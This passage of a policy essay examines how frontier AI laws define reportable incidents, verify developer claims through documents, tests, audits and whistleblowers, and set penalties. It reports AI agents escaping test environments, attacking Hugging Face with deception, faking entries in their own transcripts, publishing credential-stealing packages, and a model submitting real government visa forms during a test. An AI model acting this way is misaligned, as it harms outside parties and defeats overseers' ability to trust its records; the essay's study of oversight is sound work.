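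On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". His conclusion was defensible, but he gave it before the investigators published their evidence of deception. (California's attorney general has since announced an inquiry into the attack.)

Even if the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to send the state the date, the reason it qualified, a "short and plain" description, and a statement of whether it involved internal use. By then, OpenAI had published its own account.

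### Whether EU law covered it

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable, but their argument depends on reading the rules in light of what they are meant to achieve.

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but defines that term only for AI systems, the products that developers build around models. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. (SB 53 includes intangible property, but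 only counts losses above $1 billion.) Based on this definition alone, OpenAI probably had no duty to report.

The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, are broader and count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch argue that these breaches include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The guidelines and the Code are the most authoritative interpretations available, but neither binds the courts.

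Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI said that the unreleased model was "not intended for public release", so that model might not have triggered the duty on its own, but GPT-5.6 Sol probably did. Since a model can cause a serious incident "directly or indirectly", Sol's involvement brought the whole attack within the Act, including what the unreleased model did. It made no difference that OpenAI was running a test, because the Act itself requires adversarial testing.

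If a future attack involves only unreleased models, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI apparently did not report that incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Its report on Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence of whether the EU's duty is clear enough to make an unwilling company report.

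### Reporting before harm occurs

Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies have to report only mass casualties and enormous losses, governments will learn little they would not have known anyway. Reformers therefore want reporting rules to also cover near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused real-world harm but did not.

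LawAI's version relies on events that a developer can observe. A company would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not harm followed. It would also have to report other near misses and anything else it believed was important to public safety, public health or national security.

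OpenAI has proposed a narrower definition, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack but not the theft of OpenAI's own model weights by a foreign government, which LawAI's list includes.

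An incident at Anthropic shows how hard it is to decide which events a rule should cover. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. The model did not break into anything, so the event falls outside OpenAI's definition and may also fall outside LawAI's specific categories. Yet other developers would want to know that a model would act on a live government system when a test went wrong.

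The main drawback of broader reporting is the volume of reports. Models often break the rules of tests in minor ways, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every such attempt, the serious cases could be lost among trivial ones. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also defends limited rules, arguing that they leave room for experimentation.

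The emergency office is right that the state doesn't need to hear about every stolen password at an AI company. But LawAI's specific categories would exclude most ordinary breaches, because they mostly concern what models do and who gets hold of their weights. Minor rule-breaking by models in tests is a bigger problem, because "circumvention of controls" could include much of it. A rule could limit that category to cases where a model reaches a system outside its test environment or interferes with the company's monitoring.

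Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the first report short and requiring a fuller one only when officials ask for it or the emergency is over. The fuller report could explain how strong the containment was, whether the company had seen earlier warnings, and how long it took to notice the escape. A California developer may choose whether to amend its report, and SB 53 does not authorise the emergency office to demand a follow-up.

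A broader definition also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, since the reporting deadline starts on the day they discover an incident. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trials of "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. Aviation has similar protections. A careless company could escape punishment by confessing, so legislators might withhold protection from deliberate or repeated violations.

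### Covering internal deployment

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Staff may use such models with fewer safeguards than customers would get.

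SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's safety framework must address it, and the duty to report critical safety incidents has no exception for unreleased models. But developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others. GovAI wants incident reporting to include events during training, evaluation and internal use.

This would make the state responsible for sensitive information about unreleased products and, in some cases, about weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Officials would need secure systems, strict limits on access, and permission to share urgent findings. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not authorise it to warn other developers with the same vulnerability.

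### Periodic reports

Some risks build up without any single event that a company would have to report. To reveal these risks, SB 53 requires companies to give the state summaries of their assessments of risk from using their models internally. But LawAI points out that the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its models less thoroughly.

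LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk and on the use of AI to automate AI research. Developers would have to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level they had last reported. Arnold and Llerena note that a regular schedule also removes the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release, an advantage that evaluators such as METR have emphasised.

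Periodic reports take staff time at both the company and the agency, and they can become routine, with little changing from one quarter to the next. They are also slow. A company could finish a model, use it internally for six weeks and release it between two quarterly reports. The Hugging Face attack was over in days. Periodic reports can therefore only supplement incident reports.

### Power to revise the definitions

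The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the definition that caused trouble in the Hugging Face case. The department can only make recommendations. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power.

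LawAI wants to let the emergency office add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. This would be faster than passing a bill each time models did something unexpected. It would also give unelected officials more control over what companies must do and make it harder for companies to plan. Legislators could limit these problems by allowing the office to add reporting duties but not new restrictions on models, and by requiring public consultation.

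An agency with the power to define a rule's terms may still take years to do it. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure and left an agency to work out the details. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A better approach is to put a few clear categories in the statute, so that reporting can start at once, and let the regulator add to them.

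California may soon rewrite its definitions. In September, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the governor had told agencies to develop new safety rules. The resulting recommendations, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include broader incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026), four lawmakers had drafted bills by 1 December, but the legislature had not passed any. At the federal level, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the incident-response practices that federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary.

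### Signs that a definition is failing

A definition of an incident is probably too narrow if the public keeps learning of serious events that companies did not have to report. In November, the governor's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If California's first yearly summary of incident reports, due in 2027, lists few or none, the definition leaves out most of the events legislators need to know about.

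When a company reports one attack by its agents but not a similar one, or when competent lawyers disagree about whether a duty applied, the rule's wording leaves too much to the company's judgement. Regulators can test for this before an emergency by asking several developers how the rule applies to the same hypothetical incidents and comparing their answers.

When reviewing who must comply, regulators should look for capable models just below the compute threshold, developers with advanced models but little revenue, and companies keeping their strongest models internal for longer. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its threshold. Replacement will be necessary if the computing done when a model is used comes to matter more than the computing used to train it.

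A definition can also be too broad. If reports arrive faster than officials can read them, and hardly any lead to a follow-up question or a warning to other developers, the regulator should drop the least informative categories.

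## Checking what developers report

AI safety laws depend heavily on what developers write about themselves. Calder, the hypothetical company whose manager left a failed safeguard out of its report, would satisfy any regulator that only read the report. To find the omission, a regulator could demand documents, test the model, send in auditors or hear from staff. A careful company could pass any one of these checks without fixing the safeguard.

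### Demanding documents

Requesting documents takes few resources, and a regulator can send requests to every developer at once. A request also puts the company on record. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and a false answer can be easier to prove than the conduct it conceals.

How much a request reveals depends on its wording. If a regulator asks Calder to describe its testing, Calder can send a polished summary. If the regulator asks for the record of every test of the safeguard over the past six months, including failures, the manager has to hand over the tester's finding or commit a separate violation by hiding it. But the regulator has to know that such records exist, and someone has to read them. A company can make these requests less effective by sending thousands of pages or by telling its staff to put less in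 writing. Documents also record only what people at the company noticed, so a flaw that Calder's testers missed won't appear in them.

### The EU's first requests

In the year before it could enforce the rules, the EU's AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission still calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the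 United States, Europe and Asia.

Most of the recipients had to answer questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that these questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. The safety questions went to some developers of "the most advanced" models, which Virkkunen did not name. The Commission left out others because it was already in close contact with them. It wanted to know:

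- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A company with well-written procedures can easily answer most of these questions by describing them, whether or not its staff follow those procedures.

The Commission's later questions were about specific events. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents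 had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. These questions are harder to answer with a policy document, because the victims of an attack may have records that contradict the company's answer.

On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open formal investigations before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A company that ignores a request gets a second one before it risks a fine.

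Fifteen weeks of correspondence is slow compared with an attack that lasted days, but the requests have already given the Commission written answers that it can test against other evidence. It is less certain whether the Commission can carry out those tests. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

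### Testing the model directly

A regulator with access to Calder's model can find the problem without the missing test result. One of the regulator's engineers can reword a forbidden request, watch the model comply, and ask Calder why its report didn't mention this. With access, regulators can also find dangers that the developer missed.

Until August 2026, the Commission could not require developers to give it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI was more forthcoming than Anthropic in talks about access to new models earlier that year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the Commission can now require access. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when documents are not enough to establish whether a provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks.

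Voluntary access has already produced information that published safety frameworks do not contain. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which agents escaped test environments or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

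A developer can still prepare for a test without making its product safer. Calder could give the regulator a version with stricter filters than its customers get. It could also wait for the results and block the exact phrases the engineer used, leaving thousands of others that work just as well. Regulators can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, repeating them through an ordinary customer account, and requiring a digital fingerprint that shows whether the tested model is the one on sale. Even if a developer passes without gaming the test, the result does not prove that its model is safe.

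Testing a model reveals little about the company that built it. It can't show who inside Calder has access to the weights, whether staff use an unreleased model without safeguards, or whether managers read the risk assessments they sign. To check those things, someone has to examine the company itself.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An independent audit can cover records, staff and systems together, and a regulator with few engineers can rely on the auditor's. The usual weakness is that the company under audit hires the auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, and the company can look for a more lenient one.

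The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. A 1996 court order required plants there with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the written rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state could strike them off for inaccurate reports.

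Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $510 at the time), and some said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000. Doing the work properly cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees, so many auditors had probably not taken all the required samples.

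The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. From a sample of 473 plants, they randomly picked 233 to join it for two years, 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a thorough audit.
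- Independent technical teams measured the pollution again after a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically within a week.
- In the second year, the fund ranked auditors by accuracy, and paid the best third 52,500 rupees and the worst third 35,000.

Under the old system, 73% of the readings auditors reported for particles in chimney smoke fell just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). When the independent teams re-measured at those plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and readings were generally much higher. Under the new system, the shares were 39% in auditors' reports and 14% in the re-checks. The gap between reported and re-checked shares, which indicates false reporting, therefore fell by about half but did not disappear. In the journal version of the study, auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal.

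Plants in the new system also polluted less. The researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants about six months after the final audits and found lower concentrations at those in the new system. The journal version reports an average reduction of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest. Most studies of audits can't show this kind of effect, only whether the paperwork improved.

A second experiment in the same project doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two to four a year. Inspectors recorded more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. Duflo and colleagues suggest that too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

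### From factories to AI developers

Gujarat's results suggest that professional standards and the threat of disqualification are not enough to keep auditors honest, since its old system had both. Honest auditing also cost nearly twice as much as the audits that plants had been buying, so a law that lets developers pick the cheapest auditor will tend to produce less honest audits.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of them at once. Copying only the random assignment, or only the central fund, might produce a weaker result.

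AI developers are harder to audit. Smoke from a chimney has a measurable concentration and a legal limit, so a second team can repeat the measurement a few days later to check the first result. An AI auditor often has to judge whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself, and two competent auditors may disagree. Re-checks would still work for the more factual parts of an audit, such as whether a test took place, whether the published score matches the raw results, and who had access to the weights.

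Choosing auditors at random would help less in AI than it did in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and more willing auditors than it needed. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and few outsiders have the skills to audit them. Many of those who do have worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or depend on developers for access to models. Random selection could also expose a company's valuable secrets to auditors it hasn't vetted.

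Re-checking is easier when there are few developers. In Gujarat, an auditor who visited a plant three times a year had about a 49% chance of at least one re-check there that year. If a state re-checked 20% of yearly AI audits, a developer whose audits were false would go five years on average before a re-check. With that few developers, the state could instead re-check part of every audit.

The last difference is that improving would be harder for Calder. Many plants in Gujarat already owned pollution-control equipment that they didn't run, so they could respond to honest audits by switching it on. Calder would have to delay a product to fix the safeguard, so an honest audit might not be enough to make it do so.

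### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires a weaker kind of audit for a different kind of AI, software that scores or screens job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

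For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. In nearly all the published audits, the tools scored above 0.8 on the usual measure of fairness, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have had a bad result and not published it. An outsider can't tell which, so the researchers called the problem "null compliance". The good scores are also hard to interpret, because employers with poor scores had good reason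 not to publish them.

The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, reported that New York City's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The agency had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but state auditors identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Waiting for complaints worked poorly because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

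Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem. They cover a few well-known companies, so a missing audit or framework is easy to spot. Their computing and revenue thresholds also leave less room for interpretation than New York's definition of a hiring tool. But a developer has much more freedom over what its framework promises, and an audit against that framework can be as uninformative as no audit.

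### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine the attack on Hugging Face, although no law required it to. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

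METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI set the period for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

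The investigators could not run that model because OpenAI had deactivated it. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Any AI auditor could use this method of checking a company's records against a second source instead of trusting the company's selection.

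The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which the attacking agents had made as experiments. A future auditor may therefore have to check whether the model, as well as the company, has altered the records.

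Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly addressed OpenAI's "organizational failures". A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was also posted, argued that the report was not independent "in any sense" because OpenAI had the right to redact and could refuse future access.

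METR disclosed the restrictions, said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the agents' research into faking their own records. But METR also acknowledged that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. Even when no money changes hands, METR's need for its subjects' permission can have an effect similar to that of the Gujarat auditors' need for their clients' fees.

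A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure and let a regulator set the questions. METR had previously argued that investigators should ask whether an incident was part of a broader pattern and how the behaviour arose during training, but neither question was among the seven.

### Audits that the law requires

Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, under rules that ban financial ties and result-based fees. These rules prevent the most obvious corruption, but an auditor can still hope to win the next year's contract. Auditors in Gujarat knew what their clients wanted without being explicitly bribed.

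Illinois could strengthen its audit system before the first audits by copying more of the Gujarat design. The state could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and have its own experts repeat part of each audit. Developers would object to losing control over who sees their secrets, so the state could let them reject an auditor for a specific security reason or conflict of interest. None of this would help if a developer's framework were weak. If Calder's framework promises only to "consider" test results before release, an honest auditor will find that Calder complied as long as it considered them, even if the results were bad.

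California may go further. On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who had doubted whether anyone was complying with SB 53, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would station independent evaluators inside frontier developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the bill, summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations and treat AI that improves itself without human help as a catastrophic risk.

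California's attorney general is sponsoring the bill, and the speaker of the state assembly is a co-author. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it, though they do not speak for their companies. Mowshowitz strongly supports it but thinks it has technical problems to fix, and expects opponents to argue that it would entrench the largest developers.

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn things that a yearly auditor would miss. Calder can prepare for an audit in March, but it would find it harder to hide how it normally works every day. An embedded evaluator could also examine a model during the months when only the company's staff use it. But evaluators may come to see things as the company does. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants to another site after several years. As AB 1 passes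 through the legislature, the clauses to watch are those on who selects and pays the evaluators, and whether they can report to the state without the developer's approval.

### When compliance becomes a performance

Symbolic compliance, where a company adopts the required procedures but leaves the risk unchanged, can happen without bad faith. A compliance team may believe that its forms and meetings reduce the risk while the engineers who build the model work just as they did before.

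Research on AI companies suggests that such a gap is common. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, covering topics such as fairness, privacy and safety. They found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, and that more companies used guidelines, toolkits and documentation. Yet staff often still lacked the training and organisational support to do the work well. The researchers want regulators to put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance".

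The review covers how staff experience this work more than its effects. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so the studies can't show how often the new procedures reduced harm. Few of the interviewees are likely to have worked on catastrophic risks.

A regulator can look for symbolic compliance by asking how a company's safety procedures affected its decisions. Calder, for example, holds a review meeting before each release. The regulator could ask for a list of the releases these meetings delayed, the safeguards they changed, and the objections managers overruled. If two years of meetings changed nothing, either the products were already safe or the meetings are a formality. An evaluator could test the products to find out which. Companies might respond by staging a few minor delays, so regulators would have to check that the changes mattered.

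### Protecting people who speak up

The tester who found Calder's problem could tell a regulator that the report left it out, which manager removed it, and where to find the original record. An insider can also say whether anyone takes the review meetings seriously. A single tip like this can let a regulator ask for specific documents instead of making a vague request.

An employee who reports a problem sees only part of the company and may misunderstand a decision or hold a grudge, so a regulator should treat the report as a lead to investigate. An absence of reports is even harder to interpret, since it could mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to speak up. A company can also comply with a whistleblower law by opening a hotline and training its managers, while moving critics off sensitive projects so that they have less to report.

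When its enforcement powers began, the EU's AI Office launched a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. SB 53 bans retaliation against whistleblowers and requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

The ban on retaliation in Section 1107 of California's Labor Code protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem might not qualify, nor would most contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to act on them. It does not mention journalists, outside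 researchers or foreign regulators, so an employee in San Francisco who used the EU's tool could not count on SB 53 for protection.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the choice of recipient matters. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gave both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

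The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can raise a real safety concern and also share information that the company had good reason to protect, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. But if other staff think they could be fired for speaking frankly with an evaluator, evaluators will learn less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

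SB 53 would probably not have protected a disclosure to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Legislators could protect disclosures to anyone, but companies would then struggle to stop leaks of information that could help attackers or competitors. A narrower reform would protect disclosures to auditors and evaluators with a legal role, and require them to keep what they learn secure. If AB 1 also passes, staff could then take a concern to an evaluator in the same building.

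## Setting penalties and staffing the regulator

Proving a violation may not change a developer's behavior if the penalty is smaller than the cost of obeying the rule. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this problem in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the company would gain by breaking it.

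Suppose Marlow, a hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $50 billion, could gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing a safeguard that the law requires. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for Marlow is $1.5 billion. A 7% chance of paying the full fine would make the violation unprofitable on average, because the expected fine would be $105 million. A single state fine of $1 million couldn't deter Marlow even if the company were certain to pay it, because it would still gain $99 million.

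This calculation leaves out the harm to the public. A shortcut that saves a company $100,000 is easy to deter, even if it could lead to a catastrophe, but deterring one that brings in $100 million takes a large penalty or a vigilant regulator.

### Maximum fines

The EU caps these fines at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The fixed amount applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up that takes in €20 million a year could face a fine worth three-quarters of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the ceiling is more than €9 billion. The EU allows higher fines under its data protection law (4% of turnover) and its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms (6%).

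California's SB 53 sets civil penalties according to the seriousness of the violation, up to $1 million each. New York's cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To take away Marlow's $100 million, California would have to prove at least 100 separate violations and win the maximum for each. Under the vetoed SB 1047, the cap for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing.

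SB 53's $1 million cap on fines suits some duties better than others. Writing an incident report costs far less than that, so the fine can deter a company from skipping one to save effort. But the law also penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and following it may mean delaying a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### From the maximum to the likely penalty

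Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. If Marlow expects to pay $150 million, a tenth of the EU ceiling, the chance of a penalty has to be 67% rather than 7% to deter it. If it expects to pay less than $100 million, even a certain penalty will not deter it.

The Digital Services Act gives some idea of what to expect, because the European Commission enforces it too. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a study of misinformation laws around the world (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), describes the case against the social media platform X. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in its first decision, almost two years later. X has challenged the decision in court. TikTok made binding commitments on related concerns and paid no fine.

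The AI Act allows similar settlements. A settlement can fix a problem years before a court would, but a company that expects to settle has less reason to obey the law. Delay also weakens deterrence, since developers often replace their models within a year. A fine imposed after two years may concern a product that no longer exists, and the managers who made the decision may have left.

Other consequences also make breaking the rules more costly, the most important being an order to fix the problem. Suppose Marlow saves $100 million by leaving out the safeguard, and a regulator that catches it can order it to build the safeguard. If caught, Marlow loses the $100 million as well as paying the fine. Breaking the rule then loses money on average if the chance of being caught is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the fine. With a fine of $150 million, the order lowers the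 necessary chance from 67% to 40%. A fine of $1 million could never deter Marlow on its own, and even with the order the necessary chance is 99%, which a regulator could hardly achieve in practice. An order also can't take back what Marlow earned by releasing early.

The Commission can go further and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Marlow sells $5 billion of access to the model in Europe each year, a three-month withdrawal would cost it about $1.25 billion in sales, nearly as much as the maximum fine. But it would also harm the hospitals, banks and software companies that had built on the model, so a developer has less reason to expect a withdrawal as more customers come to depend on its model.

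A company that commits ten violations, each with an independent 7% chance of discovery, also has about a 52% chance that the regulator discovers at least one, and that discovery may lead investigators to the rest. Customers and skilled staff may leave a company with a bad record, though only if they hear about it. Victims can sue for damages, but they have to show who caused the harm, and the losses from a catastrophe could exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

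Regulators can also punish the wrong company. If Marlow might pay the same fine even when it obeys the rule, it has less reason to obey. Suppose a violator has a 10% chance of paying the full $1.5 billion and an innocent company has a 4% chance. Breaking the rule then raises the chance of a fine by only six percentage points. That adds $90 million in expected fines, which is less than the $100 million gain. Vague rules and inexperienced officials make mistaken fines more likely, so they weaken deterrence even when fines are frequent. Critics of large penalties are right that a developer facing a huge fine under an unclear rule may keep a harmless product off the market.

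### How many people the regulators have

The chance of a penalty depends on the regulator's staff. Suppose officials notice 30% of violations, prove half of those, and impose a serious penalty in half of the proven cases. The overall chance of a serious penalty is 7.5%, just enough to deter Marlow if every such penalty is the maximum. If the regulator loses a few engineers and notices only 20% of violations, the chance drops to 5% and the violation becomes profitable again, even though the law and the fine haven't changed.

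The unit responsible for using the EU's enforcement powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect in August 2026, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Within weeks, the AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies, about one for each member of the unit. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the 2026 number. Christoph warned that the Digital Omnibus, then still a proposal, would give the AI Office more work, including supervising AI products whose developer also made the underlying model.

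National authorities have been slow to start, and Marcelin found only eight of them on the Commission's list. This doesn't directly weaken the rules on frontier models, because only the Commission enforces those. Central enforcement also avoids a problem with EU data protection law, where some of the 27 countries' authorities have lacked resources or applied the rules inconsistently.

California's SB 53 does not require any state agency to test models. The attorney general's November complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers below him, which is a sizable team for one lawsuit, but they would still need engineers to tell them whether a developer's test results supported its claims.

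The federal government has engineers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with developers but can't fine anyone. If an experienced specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's budget of about $10 million would pay for 25 of them, with nothing left for computing.

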